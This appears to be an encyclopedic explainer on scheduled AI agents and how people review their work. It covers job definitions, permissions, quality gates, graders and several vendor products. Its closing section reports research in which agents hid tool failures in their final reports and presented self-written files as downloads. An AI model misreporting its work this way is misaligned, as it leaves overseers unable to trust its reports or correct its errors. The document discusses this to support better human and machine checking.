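# Scheduled AI agents and human review of their work

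## What is a scheduled AI agent?

A scheduled AI agent is an AI system that starts automatically at set times and chooses its own steps to complete a defined job. A person writes the instructions once, and the agent then does the work unattended every night or every week, leaving the result for a person to accept or reject. Software teams are the most visible users, and the companies that sell these agents publish much of the material about them.

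One typical job is keeping a product's documentation in step with its code. When programmers rename a command or remove an option, the manual can stay out of date until a customer complains. *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of a scheduling feature for its coding agent, lists this job among the feature's early uses. Once a week, the agent scans recent code changes, looks for documentation that refers to anything they altered, and proposes corrections.

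The *job* is the saved definition of this work. It holds the instructions, the schedule, the agent's permissions, the conditions a good result must meet and where the result goes. Each weekly execution is a *run*, and whatever starts a run is its *trigger*. The trigger here is the clock, but in other jobs it can be a call from another program or an event such as a new bug report. During the run, the agent reads the code changes, decides which of them matter to readers of the manual, finds the affected pages and rewrites the sentences that are no longer true. It submits these edits as a *pull request* instead of publishing them. A pull request is a proposed change to a code repository that colleagues can inspect before somebody merges it.

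The changes in the pull request must pass at least one *quality gate* before they reach the published manual. A quality gate is a point that a result cannot pass until a machine check or a person has accepted it. A documentation team might use two, first an automatic test that the links and code samples in the new text work, then an editor who reads the changes. Some weeks the job will also meet an *exception*, a case that its instructions or permissions do not cover, or that its checks reject. For example, if a programmer has removed a feature that has its own chapter in the manual, instructions about correcting sentences do not cover whether to delete the chapter or keep it with a warning for customers on the old version. A well-built job refers that decision to a person (*escalation*), while a badly built one may delete the chapter.

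### Cron, scripted clicks and chat

Computers ran scheduled work long before AI agents existed. Cron, the standard scheduler on Unix systems, starts a fixed command at set times, such as copying a database at midnight or clearing out old logs on Sunday. Robotic process automation does something similar for programs that people operate through a screen. A script clicks the buttons and fills in the fields that a clerk would, in an order that someone set in advance.

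A scheduled agent often uses the same scheduling system as a fixed script, but differs in what it does once it starts. The agents in Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments*, a page of developer documentation, start on a cron schedule. GitHub, the code-hosting service, converts plain-language instructions for agents into the ordinary configuration files of its existing automation system. For the documentation job, a fixed script could list the week's code changes and search the manual for every renamed command. It would miss a paragraph that never mentions the command but has become false because of the change, since finding that paragraph takes something like reading.

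Snowflake, a data-platform company, makes much the same distinction in a guide to its own scheduled agents. Grouping last night's failures by likely cause requires judgment that a database query can't provide. When the output is just a table of results, Snowflake recommends an ordinary scheduled query, which can be cheaper and more predictable.

Fixed steps also tend to fail visibly. If a button moves, the script that clicks it stops. Snowflake points out that a scheduled query that breaks leaves a failed status and an identifying number. Fixed steps can also fail silently, as when a backup script writes an empty file every night for months without reporting an error. But the script's author knows every step in advance and can add a test for the empty file.

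If an agent misunderstands a code change, it writes a clear, grammatical paragraph that is wrong, and the run still ends normally. Snowflake warns its customers that a "completed" status shows only that the run finished, so they have to open the transcript to learn whether the work was done. A *quiet failure* is a run that reports no error but leaves the job undone or does it wrong. Even when nothing goes wrong, free-form instructions produce output whose structure varies from run to run, so a reviewer cannot simply compare this week's result with last week's.

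A chat assistant may run on the same model as a scheduled agent and can make equally fluent mistakes, but the person who asked is there to correct a misreading right away. The assistant can also ask what the person meant. Snowflake's sample instructions for a scheduled job rule this out: "This runs unattended, so don't ask follow-up questions." When such instructions are ambiguous, the agent has to guess, and it may guess the same way every week until somebody notices.

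OpenAI's *Automations* (2026), a short training guide for users of its coding agent, Codex, advises working a task out in conversation first and scheduling it only when the agent's behaviour is right. It describes a good automation as "specific, repeatable, and easy to review". The owner of a weekly job has to plan for ease of review, which a chat user hardly needs to think about because they asked in order to read the answer.

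### Where the person stands

A person can oversee an agent in three ways. In *step approval*, the agent stops before each action and a person allows or refuses it. In *live supervision*, the agent acts without asking while a person watches and can interrupt. In *output review*, a person judges the finished result, not the steps that led to it.

OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* (2026) describes a desktop program that lets users oversee agents in several ways. The agents ask for permission before running commands that need extra privileges, such as network access. Users can follow several agents at once and comment on their changes, and the results of scheduled runs go into a review queue.

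A recurring job is designed to run without a person approving each step, however well such approval works when someone is at the desk. In another of Anthropic's examples, a job runs at 2 a.m. every night, takes the top bug from a team's issue tracker, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request. If the agent needs permission at 2:05 to install a software library, nobody is awake to give it. The run could wait until nine, but then the developer would spend the morning answering one request after another for work the job was supposed to finish overnight. If the run stops instead, the bug stays unfixed.

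Whoever sets up a scheduled job has to decide beforehand what the agent may do, and the software has to enforce that decision during the run. Codex lets a team write rules that allow certain commands to run with elevated permissions and without an approval prompt. GitHub's agents have read-only access by default, and a separate scan examines the changes they propose before the system applies them.

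Scheduled agents also mostly run without live supervision, because having someone watch each run would remove most of the benefit of scheduling it. The products keep a history of each run, but reading it later doesn't undo what the agent did. Owners can also pause a schedule, which only prevents future runs.

That leaves output review, which works well only if the output has no effect until the reviewer approves it. A pull request changes nothing in the product until somebody merges it, so the editor of the manual still approves the last step. Other jobs have no such step. Snowflake's guide recommends connecting an agent to Slack and Gmail so that it can send its reports straight to colleagues. GitLab, a rival of GitHub, suggests having agents label new issues and comment on likely duplicates. A wrong label takes a click to undo, but by the time anyone checks an email with wrong figures,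 a colleague may have acted on them. Calling both arrangements "human review" obscures whether a person approves the result before it takes effect or only checks it afterward.

### The products since January 2025

OpenAI introduced scheduled tasks to ChatGPT on January 14, 2025, as a beta feature for paying subscribers. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT's beta feature paves the way for its future* (2025) reproduces the company's announcement. The tasks were modest, such as a daily reminder to practise the guitar or an overview of financial news at market close (Fortune, 2025). The result arrived as a notification, and a poor one wasted about a minute of the reader's time.

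About a year later, scheduling became available for agents that change things. OpenAI released the Codex app on February 2, 2026. *Introducing the Codex app* (Willison, 2026), written after a few days of early access, named "Automations", which run scheduled tasks, as one of the notable new features. OpenAI reported that its staff already used them to sort bug reports daily, summarize failed software tests and write release briefings. These jobs depended on the user's computer, and as late as April 23 OpenAI's training guide told people who ran Codex locally that automations work best with the laptop awake.

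Anthropic released routines as a research preview on April 14, 2026. They run on Anthropic's servers, so a nightly job no longer depends on anybody's laptop. Events such as a monitoring alert or a new pull request can also start a run. Anthropic capped runs at 5 a day on its Pro plan and 25 a day on its team and enterprise plans, but customers can pay for more.

Two more releases came within days of each other in June. On June 9, Anthropic opened a public beta of scheduled runs for companies that build their own agents on its platform (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). Some of the uses Anthropic cites are outside programming. Teams at Rakuten, the Japanese internet company, have agents turn spreadsheets into weekly or monthly reports, and a firm called Ando has them follow up on hiring and sales conversations and send meeting reminders. These examples are customer testimonials on a vendor's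 page and don't include error rates.

On June 11 GitHub put its Agentic Workflows into public preview, for jobs such as sorting issues, analysing test failures and updating documentation. One customer, May Walter of the software company Hud.io, says in the announcement that the hard part is trusting an agent enough to merge its pull request, not getting it to open one.

GitLab followed in November 2026 with scheduled automations, a beta feature in version 19.6 that runs agents at intervals from fifteen minutes to a month. Its agents could already respond to events, such as a mention in a comment. The new feature starts them without an event, which suits work like a weekly search for stale issues. Every product in this history except the Codex app launched as a beta or a preview, and the features that let agents change code on a schedule had been public for less than a year when GitLab's appeared.

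Longer unattended work became feasible because models became able to finish longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to reporting by The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). This "time horizon" measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* expressly denies that it is the length of time an agent can act autonomously.

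A recurring job also needs more reliability than METR's best-known threshold, which is success half the time on self-contained software tasks that a program can score. A company would soon drop a weekly documentation job that failed that often. The average also hides differences between tasks. On tasks that take an expert between ninety minutes and three hours, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a company's weekly job is in that last group, one successful trial run is weak evidence that the next run will succeed.

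Tests closer to ordinary work give lower figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models tried real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, a task that calls for judgment, and the staff found none of the evaluations useful, although the newest models scored better than those of a year before (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

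How often an agent succeeds depends on the task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Most of the jobs that vendors suggest scheduling, such as sorting issues, compiling digests or checking a manual against the code, look more like monitoring.

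## How is a recurring job set up, and what happens in one run?

The owner of a recurring job makes most of the important choices before the first run, in a web form or a short configuration file. For Claude Code's routines, which Anthropic now calls scheduled tasks, the owner fills in a form with instructions, a trigger, repositories, a cloud environment, a model and a list of *connectors*. A connector lets the agent read from or write to another service, such as Slack or an issue tracker.

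Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's platform for companies that build their own agents, also accepts a text file that defines the job. A few lines at the top specify the agent, environment and schedule, and the text below them becomes the opening message of every run. In Anthropic's sample file, that message is "Run the weekly compliance scan." The message can be this short because the agent is a saved configuration. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that this configuration already contains a model, a prompt, tools and guardrails.

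### The parts of a job definition

Anthropic calls the instructions the most important part of a Claude Code job and tells owners to make them self-contained. They often start with a role, such as maintaining the user manual, and then list the steps. Each run normally starts a new session, so the agent can't see the conversation in which the owner worked out the task. A colleague would understand "check the docs like last week and skip the usual pages", but the agent has no record of last week, can't tell which pages are the usual ones, and may run when nobody is available to answer questions.

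Owners can't give consent in advance by writing a line such as "I approve any merge" in the saved prompt. Claude Code carries out the prompt as its assignment but doesn't treat it as a message from a person during the run.

The instructions also have to define success, partly so that the agent can tell when to stop. According to Anthropic's *Getting started with loops*, a schedule continues until somebody turns it off, but the task within each run ends when its goal is met. "Improve the manual" has no such end, because an agent could satisfy it equally well by rewriting three sentences or three hundred. The reviewer can also judge the result against a clear definition of success, as can any grader (a separate model call that scores the result against written criteria).

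A recurring job usually starts at a set time, which may not be the time its owner expects. In Claude Code's custom schedules, the cron expression "0 9 * * 1-5" means 9:00 on weekdays in UTC, which is four or five in the morning in New York, depending on the season. Managed Agents takes a named time zone and adjusts for daylight saving. Start times are also approximate. Claude Code jobs set for the full hour can begin several minutes late, so Anthropic suggests 9:07 instead of 9:00. Managed Agents can delay a start by up to nine minutes to spread the load on its servers. According to GitHub's *Scheduled Workflows*, an owner can write "weekly" and let GitHub's system pick the day and time. A few minutes make no difference to a job that works on a manual, but a job that reads a sales report due at 9:00 needs a margin.

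Claude Code makes a fresh copy of each chosen repository for every run, normally from its main branch, so the agent starts from work that colleagues have already merged. Unfinished edits from an earlier run don't carry over. Codex lets the owner choose whether it works in a *worktree*, a separate working copy of the same repository, or directly in the folder on the user's computer. OpenAI warns that working directly in the folder can change files the user is still editing.

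The environment is the isolated computer on which the agent works, including its network rules and installed software. By default, a Claude Code run can reach package registries, cloud providers and common development sites, and requests to any other address fail. Suppose a documentation agent tests the links in a manual, and one leads to a standards body's site that is not on the allowed list. The request fails even if the link is good, and an agent that doesn't check why it failed would report the link as broken. To prevent this, the owner can add the address, allow the whole internet or limit the test to links within the manual.

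Everyone who uses a Claude Code environment can see the variables stored in it, so passwords and access keys need to be handled separately. On Managed Agents, keys can be stored in a vault so that the agent never sees them. According to Anthropic, the agent works with a placeholder, and the platform inserts the real key only when a request is sent to an address the owner has approved.

Claude Code gives a new job every connector on the owner's account except those the owner removes. If the owner once linked a mailbox and a sales database, the documentation agent gets access to both by default, including write access. The agent's messages also go out under the owner's name.

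A fresh session has no memory of earlier runs, but the documentation job needs at least a record of where the previous run stopped. On Managed Agents, the owner can attach a memory store. Codex can return to the same conversation on each run, which OpenAI recommends when the work depends on earlier context. For a weekly check, a line in an issue tracker is enough, and it avoids some of the problems that a growing memory causes over many runs.

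The owner of a Managed Agents job can also cap its spending. Anthropic's example sets a limit of about $20 per run, so a weekly job could cost up to $1,040 a year and an hourly one up to $175,200. A run that reaches its cap pauses, so an agent that spends the money on reading may never open a pull request. The cap also indirectly limits a run's length, because an agent that keeps repeating the same steps keeps spending. Claude Code jobs draw on the owner's subscription instead. To keep costs down, Anthropic advises giving recurring work to smaller, faster models and saving the most capable one for judgment calls.

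The last part of the job's definition is where the result goes. Codex has an inbox called Triage for this, while in Claude Code the destination depends largely on what the instructions tell the agent to open, post or send.

### The weekly documentation job in full

The job below is an invented example for Claude Code. It assumes a team keeps its program in a repository named `product` and its manual in one named `manual`.

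| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Every Monday at 5:07 a.m., local time |
| Repositories | `product` and `manual` |
| Environment | Default network access, plus a script that installs the tool for building the manual |
| Connectors | Issue tracker and Slack; all others removed |
| Memory | One issue in the tracker, titled "Manual check log" |
| Spending | The owner's subscription allowance |
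| Destination | A pull request in `manual` and a notice in the editors' Slack channel |

The instructions read:

> You maintain the user manual in `manual`. Correct whatever recent changes to `product` have made false. Never edit `product`.
>
> 1. Read the latest entry in the issue "Manual check log". It names the last code change a run checked.
> 2. If an earlier pull request from this job is still open, comment on it that this week's check is waiting, and stop. Do not add to the log.
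> 3. List every change merged into `product` since the logged one. Note each new, renamed or removed command and option, and any difference in behaviour a user would notice.
> 4. Look through the whole manual for passages these changes make false, including those that never mention the changed command.
> 5. Correct each passage with the smallest edit that makes it true. Do not add or delete pages. If a change seems to require that, leave the page alone and put the question to the editor in your notice.
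> 6. Build the manual. Test its internal links and code samples, and repair anything your edits broke. If a test cannot run, say so in the pull request.
> 7. Open one pull request. Beside each edit, link the code change that made the old text false.
> 8. Post the link and any questions in the editors' Slack channel. Then log the last code change you checked.
> 9. If there is nothing to correct and nothing to ask, open no pull request and post no notice. Log the last change you checked and the number you read.
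>
> The job is done when you have marked every code change since the last log entry as "manual corrected", "no effect on the manual" or "question for the editor", and both tests pass or the pull request explains why they could not.

Step 3 counts from the last logged change, not from "the past seven days", because a scheduled run sometimes doesn't happen. When a Monday run is missed, the next one covers two weeks. If step 3 looked back only seven days, the missed week's changes would never reach the manual, and no later run would report an error.

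The agent adds to the log only at the end of the run, so if the run breaks off early, a later run repeats the work. This costs money, but no code changes are missed. However, if the editor closes a pull request without merging it, the log still records the code changes behind it as handled, and no later run will look at them again unless somebody resets the entry.

Claude Code puts its work on a new branch, a separate line of edits whose name begins with `claude/`, unless the instructions tell it to use another. To make sure that no run can write directly to the published version, the team also has to protect the main branch on GitHub, because the form has no setting for this. Anthropic cautions that such a rule doesn't stop a run if the GitHub access the owner connected can bypass it. An owner with administrator rights may well be able to bypass the rule.

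OpenAI advises owners to review the first few scheduled results and adjust the wording or frequency, even if the task worked when they tried it in conversation. Claude Code and Managed Agents both let the owner start a run on demand as a test. In Managed Agents, a scheduled job keeps using the version of the agent it was set up with, so an owner who improves the agent's prompt also has to update the job, or later runs will use the old prompt.

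### One run, from the trigger to the editor

Suppose programmers merged forty changes last week and two of them matter to readers. One renames the export command's `--format` option to `--type`. The other raises the time limit for a network request from thirty seconds to sixty.

On Monday at 5:07, or soon after, Claude Code opens a new session and copies both repositories. The agent reads the log, confirms that no earlier pull request is waiting and works through the forty changes. A text search for `--format` finds six pages. The second change takes more reading, because the manual says only that the program "gives up after half a minute". The agent finds that sentence in a chapter on connection problems and corrects it.

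Then the agent builds the manual and runs the tests. One code sample fails because the agent renamed the option in the explanation but not in the example below it, so it fixes the example and tests again. It pushes the edits to a new branch, opens a pull request that links each edit to the code change that prompted it, posts the notice in Slack and adds a line to the log. At nine the editor opens the pull request and compares the seven corrected passages with the two code changes.

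Sometimes the editor will find no pull request at nine because the run is waiting for permission. Claude Code normally runs scheduled jobs in *auto mode*, in which a second model, a classifier, allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for a person. After repeated blocks, or if the team's rules require it to ask, the run waits until someone opens it and answers.

A run can also end early without its status showing it. Like Snowflake's "completed" status, "Succeeded" in Claude Code's run history doesn't show that the agent did the work. The transcript shows whether the agent lacked a connector or couldn't reach a site. The equivalent record on Managed Agents is the session, which Anthropic describes as an append-only log, so the platform adds new events without rewriting earlier ones. Owners who think to check can reconstruct a run from these records.

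### Missed, overlapping and empty runs

Schedulers don't necessarily make up missed runs. When an owner resumes a paused Managed Agents job, it skips the runs it missed and continues from the next scheduled time. If a rate limit (a cap on how many sessions a customer can open in a given time) blocks a run, the platform records the failure and waits for the next scheduled time instead of retrying. This delays an hourly job by an hour and a weekly job by a week. More lasting faults, such as an archived environment, pause the job until someone fixes the problem.

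If Claude Code loses its connection to GitHub, it skips runs for up to 72 hours and then turns the job off. This suits a nightly job, which resumes by itself if the owner reconnects in time, but it does little for a weekly one. If the connection has lapsed when Monday's run is due and nobody notices, the job will probably be off by Thursday, and the following Monday's run won't happen either. The only sign in the editors' channel would be a missing notice, which is also what editors see in a week with nothing to correct. The log is more informative, because a run should add an entry even when there is nothing to correct.

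Two runs of the same job can also overlap. This won't happen with a weekly job that takes half an hour, but it could with an hourly job that sometimes takes seventy minutes, and the risk is higher for jobs triggered by events. In Claude Code, two updates to the same pull request start two independent sessions, and neither takes account of the other's work.

Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) recommends an event inbox for agents that respond to several sources. Each source writes an entry to a persistent list, usually a database table, instead of starting the agent directly. A separate background program takes entries from the list and starts the work. The list tracks each event's status, can discard duplicates, and keeps events if the agent crashes. In the documentation job, step 2 keeps the agent from editing the same page in two pull requests while the editor is on holiday.

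In many weeks there will be nothing to correct, and products differ in what they show the owner when that happens. Codex automatically archives runs with nothing to report, which keeps the inbox short. But it also archives a run that wrongly finds nothing, so the user won't see that run in the inbox unless they have set it to show all runs. One of OpenAI's sample jobs has the agent look for bugs in a programmer's recent work and report explicitly if it finds none that qualify. The log entry in step 9 also records how many changes the agent read. If it shows zero changes in a week when the programmers were busy, the run probably failed to read them.

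### Five products compared

The table compares five scheduling products, based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub, and on an announcement from GitLab. The Claude and GitLab rows describe the products as they were in November 2026. The Codex row dates from May, and GitHub's product was still in preview in June.

| Product | Where the run happens | Approval prompts | Default write access | Where results land |
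|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code scheduled tasks (formerly routines) | Anthropic's servers, or the customer's own | Rare; a classifier decides most cases, but a run can stop and wait | New `claude/` branches, plus all the owner's connectors | Run history, pull requests and connected services |
| Scheduled Claude Managed Agents | Anthropic's servers, or the customer's own | Not covered in the scheduling guide | Depends on the repositories and keys the owner attaches | A session record, plus whatever the instructions specify |
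| Codex automations | The user's computer, with the app open | None, unless company policy requires them | Follows the user's setting: read-only, project folder or full access | Triage inbox; file changes in a worktree or the project folder |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | GitHub's automation system | Not covered in the scheduling guide | Read-only; a scan precedes any proposed change | Issues and pull requests |
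| GitLab scheduled automations | GitLab's agent platform | Not covered in the announcement | Limited permissions of a separate service account | Comments, labels, new issues and a run history |

The write-access column probably matters most to an owner. With the same instructions, a careless documentation agent on GitHub could only propose a change, while one running in Codex with full access could alter any file on the user's computer. Codex users can avoid this by choosing a narrower setting, but must do so before the run. In read-only mode, however, any step that needs to change a file fails.

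Comparisons like this go out of date within months. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* said that Claude Code runs had no approval prompts and could use every tool of an included connector. A setting in the form restricted the agent to `claude/` branches unless the owner turned it off. By November, runs could stop for approval, Anthropic was referring customers to GitHub's own rules for control over branches, and hourly limits had replaced the daily allowance of runs. A team still relying on the June documentation would have been wrong about what the agent might do and what could delay it.

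### Who does what at Nuro and ABC Legal

Most published accounts of how companies divide work between people and agents come from vendors. Anthropic published the two accounts below as customer stories, so it had a reason to choose satisfied customers and successful overnight runs.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes overnight research at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. Its engineers start the agents by hand at the end of the day, so these aren't strictly scheduled jobs, but the runs are just as unattended. An agent studies cases that the company's driving software missed, drafts a proposal, runs experiments and continues from the results. Kai Zhou, a software engineer there, says that one agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests.

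People at Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands and choose the score that the agent has to improve, and the agent chooses the experiments. This suits work with a clear score, since the agent can check after each attempt whether the score rose. Zhou goes back to approving actions himself when the agent reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf. His account of the overnight work covers one night. It doesn't include how many of the three pull requests the team merged, how many nights produced nothing useful, what the computing cost, or whether a better score made the cars drive better.

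ABC Legal, an American company that delivers legal documents, has a larger operation with more formal roles. Anthropic's *How ABC Legal turned every employee into a builder* (2026) reports that staff first ran agents as scheduled tasks on their own desktops. Brandon Fuller, the chief technology officer, wanted the agents to run unattended and wanted one place to see which agents existed, what they cost and whether they had run the night before. He moved them to Managed Agents, and by July 2026 the company had more than fifty agents in production.

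Each agent has a name, an owner and a single job. Its prompt, tools, schedule and memory are text files in a repository, and people can change them only through an approved pull request. Most of the first builders weren't programmers. Fuller had a committee of fifteen people from finance, marketing, operations and development build agents. They copied a template and described to Claude Code what they wanted, and all fifteen had working agents within a week. Fuller says getting them used to pull requests was harder than anything to do with AI.

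One account manager used to collect court-delivery records for a customer by hand every week, then built an agent to do it in about an hour. Every day, the agent now pulls a report of matching jobs, retrieves each document and delivers it to the customer's server. The story doesn't mention anyone checking the documents before the customer gets them.

For agents that receive feedback, ABC Legal splits the work among three roles. The first agent does the job and records its actions. The second, the "harvester", collects colleagues' replies and emoji reactions from Slack hourly or daily and turns them into labelled examples of good and bad decisions. The third, the "tuner", proposes weekly changes to the first agent's prompt or settings, and a person decides whether to merge them. At ABC Legal's sister company Docketly, a reaction to a wrongly routed delivery can lead to a new routing rule within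 the week.

Anthropic reports that one agent, which checks completed deliveries, agrees with the compliance team about 98% of the time. This result is hard to judge because the story doesn't include the share of deliveries that are in order. If that share is 98%, an agent that approved every delivery would do as well. The story also doesn't include whether the compliance team saw the agent's verdict before reaching its own.

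The savings are also loosely defined. Early in the story they are "up to" about 50% of the cost of the human tasks that some agents cover, and later they are about 50% for the tasks that many agents cover. Neither figure separates out the time employees spend reviewing output. ABC Legal also judges each agent by the value it delivers relative to its running cost, and the agents report that value themselves on every run.

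Fuller says that every agent starts by making recommendations for a person to review and acts alone only after it has consistently matched human decisions. But according to the same account, most of the company's agents do a single task, and nobody grades their output. The company can trace every change made to those agents' instructions, but it may not know how often they get the work wrong.

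## How are success criteria written and checked by machine?

An owner who wants every run checked but can't read every result needs a machine to do part of the checking. The success criteria then need to be more exact than the agent's instructions. The documentation agent can work from the instruction "Correct whatever recent changes have made false," but this is nearly useless as a criterion, because no program can run it and a second model could answer "yes, done" after skimming a page.

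### Tests, graders and past results

A deterministic test is a program that always gives the same verdict for the same input. It can check that a manual builds, that its links resolve and its code samples run, or that the total in a sales report equals the sum of its rows. It costs almost nothing to run, and its verdict doesn't depend on how well a wrong answer is written. But it checks only what its author could express as a rule. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives documentation as an example of work that is hard to test this way, because it is free text. The manual in the earlier example builds whether it gives the time limit as 30 seconds or 60, so a successful build doesn't show that the limit is correct.

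Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI warns that tests written to confirm one specific change can be too strict for judging other solutions to the same problem. For example, a test might require `--type` on six pages because `--format` used to appear on six. An agent would fail that test if it sensibly deleted a redundant sentence that contained the only mention of the option on one of those pages.

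A grader can read the sentence about the time limit, open the code change and decide whether they agree. It can also judge tone, completeness or whether a source supports a claim. But the grader is a language model, so it can make confident mistakes just like the agent whose work it grades, and vague criteria make its verdicts less consistent.

The owner can also compare new results with ones that a person accepted in the past. For the documentation job, the most useful way to do this is probably to rerun the agent on an old week in which the editor approved seven corrections and see whether it finds the same seven. This shows whether a new prompt or model has made the agent worse at familiar work. It can't show how the agent will handle a kind of change that has never come up, and it treats anything the editor missed as correct.

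Past acceptance is also an imperfect standard. METR (2026) asked current maintainers of open-source projects to review 47 human-written patches (small code changes) that their projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted about 68% of them.

### The grade-and-revise loop

Claude Managed Agents has a built-in grader in a feature called Outcomes. Anthropic offered the feature as a research preview in the platform's launch announcement, *Claude Managed Agents*, and it entered public beta in May 2026. A scheduled run can start with an outcome instead of an ordinary opening message.

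The owner supplies a description of the deliverable for the agent and a *rubric*, a list of criteria, for the grader. When the agent finishes a draft, the platform starts a grader in a separate context window, so the grader gets the rubric and the draft but none of the reasoning that produced the draft. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the grader scores each criterion independently and explains which ones failed. The agent uses that explanation to revise the draft, and the platform starts a fresh grader on the new version.

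The loop stops when a draft meets the rubric or when it reaches the maximum number of rounds, which is three by default and twenty at most. It also stops if someone interrupts it or if the rubric doesn't fit the deliverable, for instance because it grades a file that the description doesn't require. The session goes idle after a pass, but also when the last permitted round ends with a draft in the folder that doesn't meet the criteria. Whatever picks up the result therefore has to read the verdict to tell which happened.

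An owner could skip the grader and put the rubric in the agent's own instructions. *Outcomes*, a tutorial for the feature (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), agrees that this helps the agent aim for the right result. But the agent then grades its own work and will report a pass whenever it believes it has passed. It won't reopen a web page it has already cited to check that the quotation is exact.

Their worked example is a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars, with up to six sources and a word-for-word quotation from each. The rubric has seven content items, and the grader must open every link, search the page for the quotation and decide whether it supports the claim. The first draft failed on two items. It discussed demand charges (fees for peak electricity use) without giving a figure, and it took a charging company's net loss from a news site when the rubric required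 the company's own filing with the American securities regulator. The second draft cited a document on the regulator's website, but the grader noticed that it was a press release the company had filed there and sent the draft back. The third draft passed about thirteen minutes after the start.

The grader seems to have missed that the loss figure was out of date. The rubric required the loss from the company's most recent annual or quarterly report, but the brief that passed gives the loss for 2024, and the run took place in May 2026. Listed American companies report every quarter, so newer filings almost certainly existed. The grader's explanation confirms that the figure comes from a proper filing but doesn't mention its age.

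In its own tests, Anthropic found that agents using Outcomes succeeded at more tasks than agents in "a standard prompting loop". The difference was at most 10 points, on the most difficult tasks, so the average gain was presumably smaller. For generated files, Anthropic reports gains of 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint presentations. These could be percentage points or relative improvements, so from a starting rate of 50%, a gain of 8.4% could mean 58.4% or 54.2%. The announcement omits the number of tasks, the model, who judged success and any further description of the baseline. If the baseline agent had one attempt and the Outcomes agent had three, some of the gain may come from trying again. The figures are reason enough to try the feature on a job, but an owner can't use them to predict how much it will help.

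### One vague criterion and four checkable ones

Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader's default failure is to approve everything. If the rubric only requires that the brief "covers demand charges", the grader can pass the brief for having a paragraph on the subject, whereas a rubric that requires a figure in dollars per kilowatt or a share of operating cost makes the grader find one. Anthropic contrasts the criterion "The data looks good" with one requiring that a file contain a price column with numeric values.

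For the documentation job, a natural first attempt is "The manual is accurate and up to date." Four criteria that a machine could check in its place are:

1. The run lists every code change merged since the last log entry and marks each one "manual corrected", "no effect on the manual" or "question for the editor". The number of changes matches the repository's history.
2. No page except the release notes still uses a command or option that one of these changes removed or renamed.
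3. For each edited passage, the grader opens the linked code change and quotes the line that made the old text false. The new text agrees with that line.
4. For each change marked "no effect on the manual", the grader opens the change, describes what a user would notice, and names the pages it searched for a description of that behaviour. It finds no passage that the change makes false.

A script can count the changes and search for old names. A grader has to check the edits and the "no effect" verdicts. Checking the "no effect" verdicts takes the most work, because in the earlier example it means reopening 38 of the week's 40 code changes. It is also the only one of the four checks that would catch the most likely serious mistake. If the agent overlooks the sentence about half a minute and marks the new time limit "no effect", the other three checks would still pass, because the count is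 right, no old option name remains and every edit the agent made is correct.

If another command still has a `--format` option, the search for old names will cause the script to reject correct pages until its author limits the search to the export command. None of the four criteria covers whether a customer can understand the new sentences.

Nowicki and Bhat also advise that a rubric describe what counts as proof and leave the method to the grader. If it prescribes a command that isn't installed, the check is skipped without warning. They also recommend ruling out foreseeable shortcuts. Their own rubric forbids the grader to accept a copy of a page when the cited link is dead, and the documentation team could likewise forbid a commit message as proof of what the code does. The rubric should also tell the grader what to ignore, or the agent will spend its rounds on matters of style. Owners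 who don't know where to start can give a model an accepted result, ask what makes it good, and turn the answer into criteria. The documentation team has many merged pull requests it could use.

### Why an agent's own report is weak evidence

At the end of every run of the documentation job, the agent writes the pull request's description, the Slack notice and the log entry. If it failed to read half the code changes, its claim to have read them comes from the same faulty run. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, that checks of success should rest on evidence outside the model's own account. Asking the model whether it believes it succeeded doesn't meet that standard.

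Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents' final reports hide a failure in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* They borrowed the idea from research on employees who conceal bad news from their bosses, and called the agents' version *agentic upward deception*. It occurs when the final report makes the run look successful but the record of the run shows a failure. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

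Guo and colleagues gave 200 tasks to eleven models and built an ordinary fault into each task. A tool for reading files was broken, a file didn't contain the answer, or the document to download didn't exist. The instructions did not pressure the agents to hide anything. The researchers then used another model to judge whether the final answer disclosed the problem, and they counted an agent as honest if it gave any hint that its material was invented.

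When the reading tool was broken, the agents answered without reporting the fault in an average of 62.5% of tasks, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. When the file opened but didn't contain the answer, the average was 76%. When the document to download didn't exist, agents didn't report the failure in 61% of tasks, and in 45% of tasks they wrote a file of their own and presented it as the download.

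Strict output formats increased the rate of unreported failures. When Guo and colleagues removed the required format, such as a choice between fixed options, for three models that had done badly, their rates fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. Owners of recurring jobs tend to keep the format the same so that they can compare results from week to week. A form with no field for "could not check" may therefore encourage an agent to fill in something false. An explicit instruction not to guess and to report problems also cut the same three models' rates, from 64–83% to 25–50%. Telling the documentation agent to admit when a test can't run is therefore worthwhile, but the team shouldn't rely on the instruction. The team can have GitHub run the tests on the pull request and display the result there, so that the agent doesn't report it.

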